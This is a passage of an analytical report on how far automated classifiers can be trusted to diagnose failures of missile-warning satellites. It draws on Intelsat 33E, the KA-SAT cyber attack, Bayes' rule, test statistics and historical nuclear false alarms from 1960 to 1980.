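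The Space Review wrote that at least a few people in Washington must have considered Chinese sabotage, because China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in January 2007. That test was in low orbit, so it was no evidence that China could reach a satellite at 36,000 kilometres. Still, nobody outside government could rule out an attack, and the US government's silence left room for rumours.

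### The break-up of Intelsat 33E

Intelsat 33E, a large communications satellite, broke up on 19 October 2024 in the geostationary ring, where most American warning satellites also orbit. MITRE's *Strengthening Space Economic Resilience* (2025) reports that radio monitoring by the company Kratos detected a loss of telemetry, the data the satellite sends about its own condition, at 04:18 UTC. Public confirmation from the Pentagon and commercial telescopes came nearly 20 minutes later. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* dates the break-up to about 04:30. *Rapid Tracking and Cataloging Fragmentation in Orbit Using Three Telescopes*, by Pavy, Baral and colleagues, cites radio data showing that the satellite was still transmitting until then.

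If both times are right, the satellite lost its telemetry about 12 minutes before it fell silent. This would fit a fault that spread from one part to another better than a sudden collision. But the monitors may have been following different signals. The owner and the manufacturer are best placed to settle this because they have the telemetry.

The French space agency, where Pavy and colleagues work, used telescopes in France, Chile and Réunion to find the fragments. Its first observations began on the evening of 20 October, nearly 38 hours after the break-up. When the software found three or more consistent measurements that matched no known object, it assumed a circular orbit, predicted where the object would go and pointed a telescope there. The agency observed one object 26 times that night, about every 20 minutes. Once the software had enough measurements to calculate a proper orbit,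 it ran that orbit backwards to check whether the object had come from Intelsat 33E. This check was necessary because a rocket stage had broken up in the same region six weeks earlier.

The French agency catalogued 40 fragments within three days and 80 within 100 days. The American catalogue grew much more slowly. NASA counted 18 fragments in it on 13 January 2025, and *Distribution and Evolution of the Debris Cloud* (2026) gives 36 as of February 2026. Two governments with records this different would disagree about the number of fragments before they began to discuss why a warning satellite had been lost.

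Tracking the fragments of Intelsat 33E did not settle why the satellite broke up. *Observation of the Fragmentation Cloud of the Intelsat 33E Breakup* (Cerutti-Maori, Carloni and colleagues) calls it an explosion. Pavy and colleagues (2025) leave open whether it was an explosion or a collision. Intelsat (2024) declared the satellite a total loss after two days and set up a review board to find the cause.

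Clinton Clark, an executive at the tracking company ExoAnalytic, was more confident in an opinion article for Via Satellite. He wrote that it took coordinated observations from several sites and days of analysis to resolve the debris field, and that "we confirmed there was no adversary involvement". He gave no evidence for this, and his company sells the kind of tracking he recommended. Telescopes could have shown that no known spacecraft was nearby, but they could not have ruled out a harmful command sent by radio.

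### A cyber attack with no trace in orbit

On 24 February 2022, shortly before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems lost their connection to the KA-SAT communications satellite. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), an intruder got into the ground network through a badly configured remote-access device, moved to the part used to run the service, and sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, so they could no longer join the network. Viasat, the American company that owned the service, found no evidence that the attack had impaired the satellite.

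Someone watching only the satellite's orbit would have noticed nothing. The useful evidence was in network logs and damaged modems, which Viasat, its contractor and a forensic firm examined. A similar attack on the ground station of a warning satellite could leave the owner without data while the satellite kept working normally. Radio monitors might then detect that it was still transmitting, which would suggest that the problem was on the ground. MITRE proposes combining such radio data with cyber warnings, because separate organisations often hold the relevant information and do not share it quickly.

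Viasat's staff saw hostile traffic during the attack and largely stabilised the network within hours. The company published its account of the intrusion 34 days later. Canada and its allies did not blame Russia until 10 May, 75 days after the attack (Global Affairs Canada, *Statement on Russia's malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine*, 2022). The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs inferred the purpose from the timing and the targets, which included the Ukrainian armed forces (*MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine*, 2022). The invasion made the motive fairly obvious, but investigators would have less evidence before a war had begun.

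### What programs can infer from telemetry

Telemetry includes readings such as battery voltage, fuel pressure, temperature and the speed of the wheels that turn the spacecraft. The simplest alarm goes off when one of these passes a fixed limit. A learned model trained on normal telemetry can detect subtler changes because it checks each reading against the others. It might flag a battery that is too warm for the power it is supplying, even though its temperature is within the limit.

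The order in which the readings go wrong helps engineers locate the fault. If the charging current rises first, then the battery temperature, and then other equipment loses power, engineers would suspect the charger first. If every reading is normal until all of them stop at once, the cause could be a violent impact, a broken transmitter or a failure on the ground. A program can sort through thousands of readings in seconds and give engineers a short list of places to look.

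A classifier goes further and matches the pattern to known causes, but it has almost no real attacks to learn from. If all its training examples are faults, it will assign an attack to whichever fault it most resembles. An anomaly detector avoids this mistake, but it flags an attack and a new kind of fault in the same way. Developers can simulate attacks, but a network can easily learn the simulator's quirks instead of the signs of an attack, as happened with the detectors of close approaches.

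Telemetry is also least complete for the most serious failures. A satellite that breaks up may send only a few seconds of unusual readings, or none. An intruder who controls the ground network could falsify the readings.

### What programs can infer from debris

Programs that analyse fragments mostly use orbital mechanics, which needs no training examples. *Analysis of Recent CZ-6A Rocket Upper Stage Fragmentations*, by Wacker, Klinner-Teo and colleagues, applies one such program to a Chinese rocket stage that broke up in November 2022. The program calculates the fragments' past orbits and looks for the time when the fragments were closest together. It then finds the point on the rocket's orbit where all the fragments' orbits nearly cross, and calculates how fast and in which direction each piece flew off.

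Using 714 fragments, the program dated the break-up to 05:19 UTC. Using only the 96 fragments catalogued in the first 12 days, it gave 05:37. An early estimate can be accurate to within about 20 minutes, but even the smaller sample took nearly two weeks to collect. The fragments flew off mainly in two directions, which may help identify the cause, but Wacker and colleagues describe an accidental explosion only as the assumed cause.

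In principle, trackers can tell a collision from an explosion by how the fragments move. An explosion pushes the pieces apart but leaves their combined momentum unchanged, whereas an object that hits the satellite adds its own. The difference can be tiny. If a one-kilogram object hit a satellite with the mass of Intelsat 33E, 6,575 kilograms, at one kilometre per second, it would change the average velocity of the wreckage by only 0.15 metres per second. If the trackers missed 3 percent of the mass, and those pieces were moving 10 metres per second faster in one direction than the rest, the error would be about twice as large as that change.

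It is easier to find out why a satellite failed if a network was already recording it. *Advanced Debris Analysis Techniques Enabled by Rich Persistent Datasets* describes how observations from before a break-up made it possible to notice unusual behaviour almost in real time. Such records could also show that another spacecraft had been nearby. But even clear proof of a collision would not show whether debris or a small weapon had hit the satellite, unless someone could trace where the object had come from.

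Secrecy limits both methods. The owner of a warning satellite is unlikely to publish telemetry that reveals how well its sensors work, so an accused state could not check a program's finding that it had attacked the satellite. The accused state also could not easily prove its innocence with its own secret tracking data. Both sides can usually observe large fragments, so debris is the easier evidence to compare.

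### How long a decision can wait

Once a satellite has reported a missile attack, about 26 minutes may remain before impact. The investigations into these failures took far longer. Most of the dates given for them are the dates of public announcements, so insiders probably knew more, and knew it earlier. But secrecy cannot explain all of the delay. It took 38 hours for the French telescopes to start observing Intelsat 33E, and at least 11 weeks for the inspectors to reach DSP-23.

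Leaders can find out whether missiles are on the way without knowing why a satellite failed. If an enemy disabled it to hide a launch at that moment, ground radars should detect the intercontinental missiles about 15 to 20 minutes later, provided the radars cover their route. If they detect nothing, that launch did not happen. The enemy could still launch later, and the satellite's owner would have less warning than usual until other satellites filled the gap. According to the Department of Defense memo, launching a replacement satellite in 1978 would have taken at least 45 days.

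Leaders can therefore wait for the diagnosis before deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, as long as other sensors work and detect no attack. Waiting is safer if the state has submarines or other forces that would survive a first strike. If a launch alert arrives during the outage, the diagnosis will almost certainly come too late, and leaders must judge the alert with the sensors that still work.

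The situation is more dangerous if several satellites fail together. Suppose each of six satellites fails at random once in ten years on average. After one failure, the chance that any of the other five will fail within a day is about one in 730. A second failure within a day would therefore strongly suggest a common cause, which could be an attack, a solar storm or a shared software error. Operators could check for a storm within minutes, but a software error might take much longer to find. A state that kept most of its nuclear weapons in silos would be under pressure to act before operators found it.

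Leaders have hours or days to make other decisions, such as whether to disperse mobile missiles, attack an anti-satellite unit or publicly accuse another government. A program that quickly showed that a battery had been overheating since the previous day could stop them from taking a provocative step. If it wrongly ruled out a fault, it could encourage such a step while engineers were still investigating.

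## How far an automated alarm should be believed

When a classifier labels a satellite failure as an attack, the chance that it is right depends on how often it makes mistakes and on what share of satellite failures really are attacks. Attacks on warning satellites are so rare that even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

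posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the alarm, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an alarm if there is an attack, divided by the probability of an alarm if there is none. For a classifier, this is the share of attacks it catches divided by its false positive rate, the share of harmless events it flags as hostile. The prior odds are usually based initially on the base rate, the share of examined events that are hostile.

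*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), on investigations of suspected medical misconduct, gives an example in which a positive test multiplies the odds of having a disease by 90. But the disease is so rare that someone who tests positive is still over 11 times more likely to be well than ill.

An alarm is evidence of an attack only if the program flags attacks more often than it flags harmless failures. If it flags 90 percent of each, the likelihood ratio is one and an alarm does not change the estimated probability of an attack. Similarly, Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a safety test result provides no evidence about whether an AI model is safe if safe and unsafe models produce that result equally often.

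Except where a named source supplies them, the numbers in the examples below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

### Screening thousands of pairs

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 pairs of satellites, one of which involves a hostile approach. The detector catches every hostile approach and has a false positive rate of 1 percent. It will flag the hostile pair and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so each alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, the same as the rate of hostile approaches.

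Computer security researchers have struggled with this problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that programs that detect network intruders would need very low false positive rates to be useful. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still flagged around one harmless event in a hundred, with only rare exceptions getting this down to one in a thousand. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that requiring more suspicious signs before flagging a person reduces false positives very quickly, but a system starts to miss real targets if it requires too many.

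Test results can hide the problem, because developers usually include far more hostile cases than an operator would see. Kwon and Yoon report that PairWatch, their detector of close approaches, had a precision (the share of alarms that are true) of 0.917 at a false positive rate of about 1 percent. But 11 of the 93 windows in that comparison contained real approaches. If only one window in 10,000 did, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1 percent.

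### The same alarm in peacetime and in a crisis

Suppose a warning satellite has failed, and a classifier catches 95 percent of attacks and flags 1 percent of harmless failures. An alarm from it then has a likelihood ratio of 95. The table shows how likely an attack is after the classifier has examined the failure, depending on how likely it seemed beforehand.

| Probability of attack beforehand | After an alarm | After no alarm |
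|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.0005% |
| One in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.005% |
| One in 100 | 49% | 0.05% |
| One in ten | 91% | 0.6% |
| One in two | 99% | 4.8% |

If one peacetime failure in 10,000 is caused by an attack, officers who receive an alarm should keep looking for a fault. Leaders in a crisis who put the probability at one in ten before the alarm should take the same alarm as strong evidence of an attack. The classifier's output is identical in both cases, so the different conclusions come from the prior belief. If the leaders are too fearful and the right prior is one in 100, the probability of an attack after the alarm is only about 50%.

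The last column shows how automation could calm a crisis. If leaders think there is a 10 percent chance of an attack and the classifier finds a harmless fault instead, the probability falls to 0.6 percent. That figure assumes the classifier misses only 5 percent of attacks, and its miss rate is much harder to establish than its false positive rate.

Leaders also have little evidence for choosing a prior. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes such probabilities as "fuzzy" because so few relevant events exist. Advisers could therefore calculate the result for several priors, as in the table, to see whether the choice of prior changes the decision.

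The same evidence is also easy to count twice. If intelligence officers have already raised their estimate of the probability of an attack because Russian satellites are manoeuvring, and a classifier then flags those manoeuvres, the alarm should raise the estimate by much less than its likelihood ratio suggests.

### How warning centres have treated prior beliefs

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian organisation that assesses missile warnings, has used prior beliefs in a similar way. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how false warnings could lead to war between the United States and Russia. Its *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence.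 Positive indications from any two of these justified high confidence that an attack was under way.

In a nuclear crisis, strategic intelligence might already count as one positive indication. According to Blair, NORAD also treated an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a positive indication of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Strategic intelligence and an unexplained satellite failure could therefore have satisfied the rule before any sensor had detected a missile. Blair was describing Cold War procedures, and current ones may differ.

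It makes sense to require less evidence when an attack is already more likely, but an outage deserves only as much weight as its likelihood ratio justifies. If unexplained outages occur by chance about once a month, the probability of one on any given day is about one in 30. An outage can then multiply the odds of an attack that day by at most 30, even if an attacker would be certain to cause an outage.

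Harmless alarms also continue during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues report that the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. Operators call these conferences when one sensor system first indicates a possible attack. At those rates, a 30-day crisis would produce roughly 4 to 21 conferences without any attack.

The threshold for an alarm depends on its purpose. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that may since have been replaced. The instruction allows operators to trade detection against false reports, but states that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders want the fastest possible report of a regional missile attack and accept more false ones, but the instruction leaves "little room for error" in warning of a nuclear attack on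 North America.

Regional and nuclear warning use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations, but a report that is good enough to send troops to shelter may be too weak for a nuclear decision. In peacetime, operators of the regional system must take two separate actions to release a report, which reduces accidental releases. Hayes notes that a site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis. False regional reports could then become more common just as leaders become more willing to believe them.

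### What a small test can show

The examples so far treat the error rates as known, but a buyer has to estimate them from tests. If a detector's true miss rate is *p*, the probability that it catches all of *n* independent events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*. Medical researchers have used this kind of reasoning for decades. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) cites a 1983 paper in which Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

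PairWatch caught all 11 real approaches in its test and, leaving out one unusual formation, flagged none of 82 harmless windows. These samples are so small that the true miss rate could still be as high as about 24 percent, and the false positive rate as high as about 3.6 percent. Kwon and Yoon write that the program could scan about 60,000 pairs without a false alarm, but a rate of 3.6 percent would produce over 2,000 false alarms per scan. The real number might be far lower, but 82 windows are too few to show that.

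Both limits assume that the windows are independent. But the 11 approaches came from two groups of Russian spacecraft, and a detector that recognises one manoeuvre by a spacecraft will probably recognise the next. If the 11 windows counted as only two independent events, one for each group, the miss rate could be as high as 78 percent. The limits also assume that the developers fixed the threshold before the test, which Kwon and Yoon did not do.

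Kaur also suggests judging a perfect score by how much better one miss rate explains it than another. Catching 11 out of 11 favours a miss rate of 5 percent over one of 20 percent by about 6.6 to one, but favours 1 percent over 5 percent by only about 1.6 to one. A result like this can help rule out a poor detector but can hardly distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

False alarms can be tested on a much larger scale. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that about 2,995 trials without an error are needed to show that an error rate is below 0.1 percent. Showing a rate below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 trials. The public catalogue contains enough ordinary satellite traffic for a test of that size, although developers would need to include many different satellites.

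Missed attacks are harder to measure. To show a miss rate below 5 percent, a developer would have to test the detector on 59 independent attacks, and it would have to catch all of them. There are far too few real attacks for such a test, so developers would have to simulate them. The result would then depend on how closely the simulation matched what an enemy would do.

### Confidence scores

Many classifiers attach a score to each label, such as "attack, 95 percent". The scores are calibrated if they match how often the program is right, so that about 95 of every 100 events labelled "attack, 95 percent" really are attacks. A neural network's raw scores are often not calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) examines a network that decides whether an image contains a vehicle, and finds that its scores are too close to zero and one. Developers can correct this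 by adjusting the scores based on known outcomes. But *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the usual methods need labelled examples from the setting in which people will use the program. Very few such examples exist for attacks on warning satellites.

A score may also reflect the base rate of attacks in the classifier's training data. A classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and faults might give a failure a 95 percent probability of being an attack. If its scores are accurate for that mixture, the evidence has raised the odds of an attack from even to 19 to one, a likelihood ratio of 19. Where only one failure in 10,000 is an attack, the correct probability is about 0.2 percent. For leaders who start with a one in ten probability of attack, it is about 68 percent. Nobody can interpret the score properly without knowing what mixture of cases the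 developers used.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which scores became less reliable on unfamiliar data even though accuracy partly held up. Newer models may do better. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image classifiers stayed well calibrated on difficult images that made older ones much less reliable. However, the researchers could check the scores because they knew what each image showed, while an operator who receives the first alarm of a war cannot check its score in time.

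### Sensors that share a fault

If two classifiers each have a likelihood ratio of 95 and their errors are independent, alarms from both multiply the odds of an attack by about 9,000. Where one failure in 10,000 is caused by an attack, this raises the probability of an attack from 0.01 percent to 47 percent.

Now suppose the two programs use the same orbit records, and that when the first raises a false alarm, the second also raises one 50 percent of the time. During an attack, the second program raises an alarm 95 percent of the time. The second alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.9 (95/50), and the probability of an attack after both alarms is 1.8 percent. Treating the two programs' false alarms as independent would give a probability about 26 times too high.

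Kaur cites a mathematical result, the data processing inequality, which implies that reprocessing an observation cannot add information that it did not contain. This limit applies to tools that combine several detection models. The Aerospace Corporation (2024), an American non-profit research company, describes a system called DARS that examines spacecraft telemetry for signs of lasers, radio interference and cyber intrusion. DARS uses multiple models partly to reduce false positives. This should help when one model misinterprets good data, but a faulty sensor or altered telemetry could mislead all of them.

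Even different kinds of sensor may share a weakness. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cautions that two sources may not be entirely independent unless analysts fully understand what makes each uncertain. A satellite and a radar detect different things, but their data might pass through the same software or communications link, or the same analyst might apply one mistaken assumption to both.

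China may depend more heavily on software to prevent false alarms. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China probably lacks the safeguard of waiting for two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack and is looking for technological solutions instead. Better software could extract more from each sensor's data, but it could not replace a radar's independent check when a satellite's data are wrong.

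### War and deception

Error rates measured in peacetime may not hold in a war. Satellites would manoeuvre more often, jamming would become more common and operators might abandon their usual schedules. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington non-profit, warns that AI may fail in a real nuclear crisis because developers have no data from one. Alarm rates can change greatly. The share of observations flagged by the programs trained on Russian satellites' usual behaviour eventually rose more than a hundredfold, perhaps only because the programs had gone out of date.

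If the false positive rate of the classifier that examines satellite failures rose from 1 to 10 percent in wartime, its likelihood ratio would fall from 95 to 9.5. An alarm would then raise the probability of an attack from a prior estimate of 10 percent to 51 percent, instead of 91 percent. Leaders who still used the peacetime rate would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack.

An enemy may also try to deceive the classifier, either by making an attack resemble a fault or by making harmless events resemble attacks. If attacks can be disguised, the absence of an alarm is less reassuring. If deception let half of all attacks through, a harmless label would reduce a 10 percent suspicion of attack to about 5 percent, compared with 0.6 percent when the classifier misses only one attack in 20. Staged false alarms make every later alarm less credible, and a third state might use them to set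 two rivals against each other. Random test cases reveal little about either danger, because a capable enemy would look for the cases that the classifier handles worst.

### Questions to ask of a test report

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for testing American military AI, though it does not cover generative AI or programs that learn by trial and error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, recommends separate and probably stricter tests for nuclear-related systems. Someone buying or overseeing a classifier for warning satellites could begin with these questions:

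- How many independent hostile events did the test include, and how many were real? The manual requires testers to define which data are real and which are synthetic. The results for each should appear separately, since good scores on simulated attacks can hide poor scores on real ones.
- What are the worst error rates that the results allow? A claim of "no misses" needs the number of trials and an upper limit beside it. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the American standards agency, warns that common ways of reporting AI tests may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.
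- What share of alarms would be true at the expected base rate? The answer should cover peacetime and several levels of suspicion in a crisis.
- Who kept the test data, and when did the developers set the threshold? The manual requires an independent set of test cases that the developers never receive and that shares no examples with the training data.
- How much worse did the classifier perform with unfamiliar events, missing sensors and deliberate deception? The manual requires tests with examples unlike the training data, and with attempts to corrupt or evade the program.
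- What mixture of attacks and harmless events do the confidence scores assume, and what known outcomes did the developers use to check them?
- Which sensors, data links and training examples does the classifier share with the systems that will confirm its alarms?
- How will operators discover that the program has gone out of date, and who can switch it off?
- How well do the operators and the classifier perform together under realistic time pressure? CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical scores may not correspond directly to performance in operations, and the Federation's report recommends testing the people and the program as one team.

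## Checking an alarm against independent evidence: the record of false alarms

An officer who doubts an alarm can look for evidence collected by a different sensor and processed by a different computer. American, Soviet and Russian officers had to do this quickly in six well-known false alarms between 1960 and 1995. The times in the table are the best available estimates, and some come from memoirs or interviews.

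| Date | What the warning system indicated | How long the doubt lasted | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | Missiles approaching over the Arctic | Unknown | The computer predicted no points of impact |
| 23 May 1967 | Jamming of American radars | About 10 minutes | Forecasters had observed a solar storm |
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet attack | 6 to 8 minutes | Sensors showed no missiles |
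| 3 June 1980 | A changing number of Soviet missiles | A few minutes | Sensors showed no missiles, and screens disagreed |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Up to 23 minutes | An officer's judgement, then no sign of missiles on radar |
| 25 January 1995 | One missile rising near Norway | About 8 minutes | Radar showed it heading away from Russia |

A modern classifier could have prevented some of these alarms, but it would probably have made at least one more convincing.

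### The two-sensor rule

A warning satellite detects the heat of a burning engine, while a radar detects a solid object by its echo. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an inquiry by two US senators, calls this combination a "fundamental and critical design feature" of American warning. It works because few things cause false alarms in both sensors. A forest fire is hot but does not climb into space, and the Moon returns a radar echo but has no exhaust plume.

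But both sensors detect a real rocket whatever its purpose. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during training. One at first seemed as if it might land in the United States, so American officers had to assess its path as well as confirm that it was real.

The US military assessed missile warnings in three stages. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at four command posts. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but as of October 1980 nobody had called one. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, about seven a day, and 147 more to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four threat assessment conferences took place in 1979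 and 1980.

### Real objects that looked like missiles

In October 1960 the warning radar at Thule in Greenland had been in service for only a few days. According to Ray's declassified Air Force history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the radar swept the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. The computer estimated an object's path from the points where the object crossed the beams. The rising Moon entered the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, the upper one, which set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer had predicted no impact points.

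The slow crossing was another clue, because a missile 2,000 kilometres away and climbing at two kilometres a second would have crossed from one fan to the other in about a minute.

Popular accounts are more dramatic. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says that the radar indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Neither Ray nor *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, mentions that figure. The study adds that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, also treated the alarm as false.

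Engineers then stopped the Moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Satellites, their fragments and electrical interference from vehicles near the antennas also caused false alarms until the engineers dealt with them. A modern classifier could learn to ignore all of these, but only after someone had recorded and labelled examples. In its first week at Thule, it would have had no examples of a moonrise to learn from. A simple rule was enough for the Moon, because astronomers can calculate its position for any minute.

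The Soviet alarm of 1983 came from satellites. According to DW's *Risk of nuclear war grows amid new arms race* (2025), Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre near Moscow when the system reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov later recalled that the computer had rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". He doubted it anyway, because the system was new and he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars never detected anything. The usual explanation is that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

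Accounts differ about what Petrov did. According to DW, he waited instead of passing the alert up the chain of command, and so probably prevented a retaliatory strike. Petrov said he telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction. Even if he had reported the alert as genuine, his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, which Russian specialists describe as standard procedure. The evidence is mostly retired officers' recollections, so it is hard to say how close the Soviet Union came to launching.

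Software trained on examples of reflected sunlight might have rejected the 1983 signals, because a reflection does not accelerate like a rocket. Without those examples, it could have rated the alarm as reliable as the Soviet computer did. Petrov's best argument was that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only a few missiles, and a program that analyses only infrared data cannot make that argument. It would also be weaker today, because governments now worry about small nuclear strikes meant to frighten an opponent or disable its command system.

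Russia's 1995 false alarm was caused by a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the aurora. Its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile might have begun a larger attack by blinding Russia's radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Analysts still disagree about how seriously Russian commanders took the threat.

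Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. A classifier could have correctly identified the object as a large rocket and still caused harm if its only category for large rockets was "missile". A program that compared new tracks with a list of announced launches would have been more useful, if someone had entered Norway's notice.

### Machine learning for launch detection

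In 1980, the American early warning system already recognized launches automatically by comparing infrared signals with those of earlier Soviet missiles, according to Senators Hart and Goldwater. Its operators had to make it sensitive enough to catch every launch without producing too many irrelevant detections, which the senators called "a continuing problem".

Machine learning may improve this trade-off. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the Space Force. The software uses factors such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it is likely to be a missile. The paper, written in November 2026, gives no later update, and neither the company nor the Space Force appears to have published test results or announced that operators now use the software.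 The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also plans to use AI to combine data from satellites, radars and other sources.

The most plausible benefit of AI is fewer routine alarms. If officers no longer had to examine seven harmless events a day, they could give more attention to the remaining alarms. But a program trained on data from past missiles might dismiss a new type of missile as a false track. Even if radars detected it later, leaders would have lost the extra minutes of warning that satellites are supposed to provide.

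Agahi also suggests using AI to recognise faulty sensors. That would not have been enough in 1979 or 1980, when the sensors were working and the false data came from computers and communications equipment further along the warning chain.

### False data from working sensors

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the underground control centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

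In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), Wright notes that the warning appeared at several command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch. But all the posts received it from NORAD's computer system, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

Officers found the error by checking the sensors directly. The Union of Concerned Scientists says this took six minutes, at which point satellite data had failed to confirm an attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the false data lasted three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. A headline in a later National Security Archive posting states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, but it probably omits the word "no" by mistake. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had considered the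 warning very probably false almost from the start.

Software that simulated an attack was being used to test the computers, and its output somehow reached the live warning system. Newspapers wrongly reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and that story is still common. Hartinger, the general in charge of NORAD, wrote in March 1980 that tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

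Before the site opened, test data entered the live system twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980) reports that in the first case a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real, and that staff recognised the error immediately.

A classifier would probably have done harm during the false alarm of November 1979. The test data that caused the alarm were meant to look like a Soviet attack, so a good classifier would have labelled them as one, and officers might have taken the label as confirmation. A program that tried to trace each missile on the screen back to a satellite or radar measurement would have been more useful, because it would have found no such measurements.

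The alarm of 3 June 1980 was less convincing. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip started replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. Hart and Goldwater report that SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles at 2:26 a.m. and more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. SAC's screens cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

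Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack and differed between command posts. SAC and the Pentagon could check the sensors because satellites and one type of radar sent them data directly rather than through NORAD. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

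This alarm may also be the source of a famous story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. An aide woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979 in its 2012 collection, as does Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The Global Issues article is a repost of one by Kimball (2019), but Kimball's own version gives 3 June 1980.

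June is more likely, because PBS puts the 1979 alarm shortly before nine in the morning, whereas the June alarm began in the middle of the night. The figure 2,200 also contains only twos and zeros, which is what the faulty chip would have produced, although the figure 250 does not fit this pattern.

NORAD produced the same false warning on 6 June while trying to find the cause, and SAC's crews started their engines again. But in July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

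The repairs did not require AI. Engineers added a display and software so that NORAD could check the messages its equipment was sending to other command posts, which it previously had no way to see. They also changed the line tests so that the tests no longer resembled attack warnings. A document published by the National Security Archive describes a secure voice line that allowed officers to overrule false computer data. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

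The most useful evidence was the disagreement between the screens at the different command posts. A program that compared all the screens could have found it in seconds, but a classifier given only the data on SAC's screen could not have detected it.

### Radars blinded by the Sun

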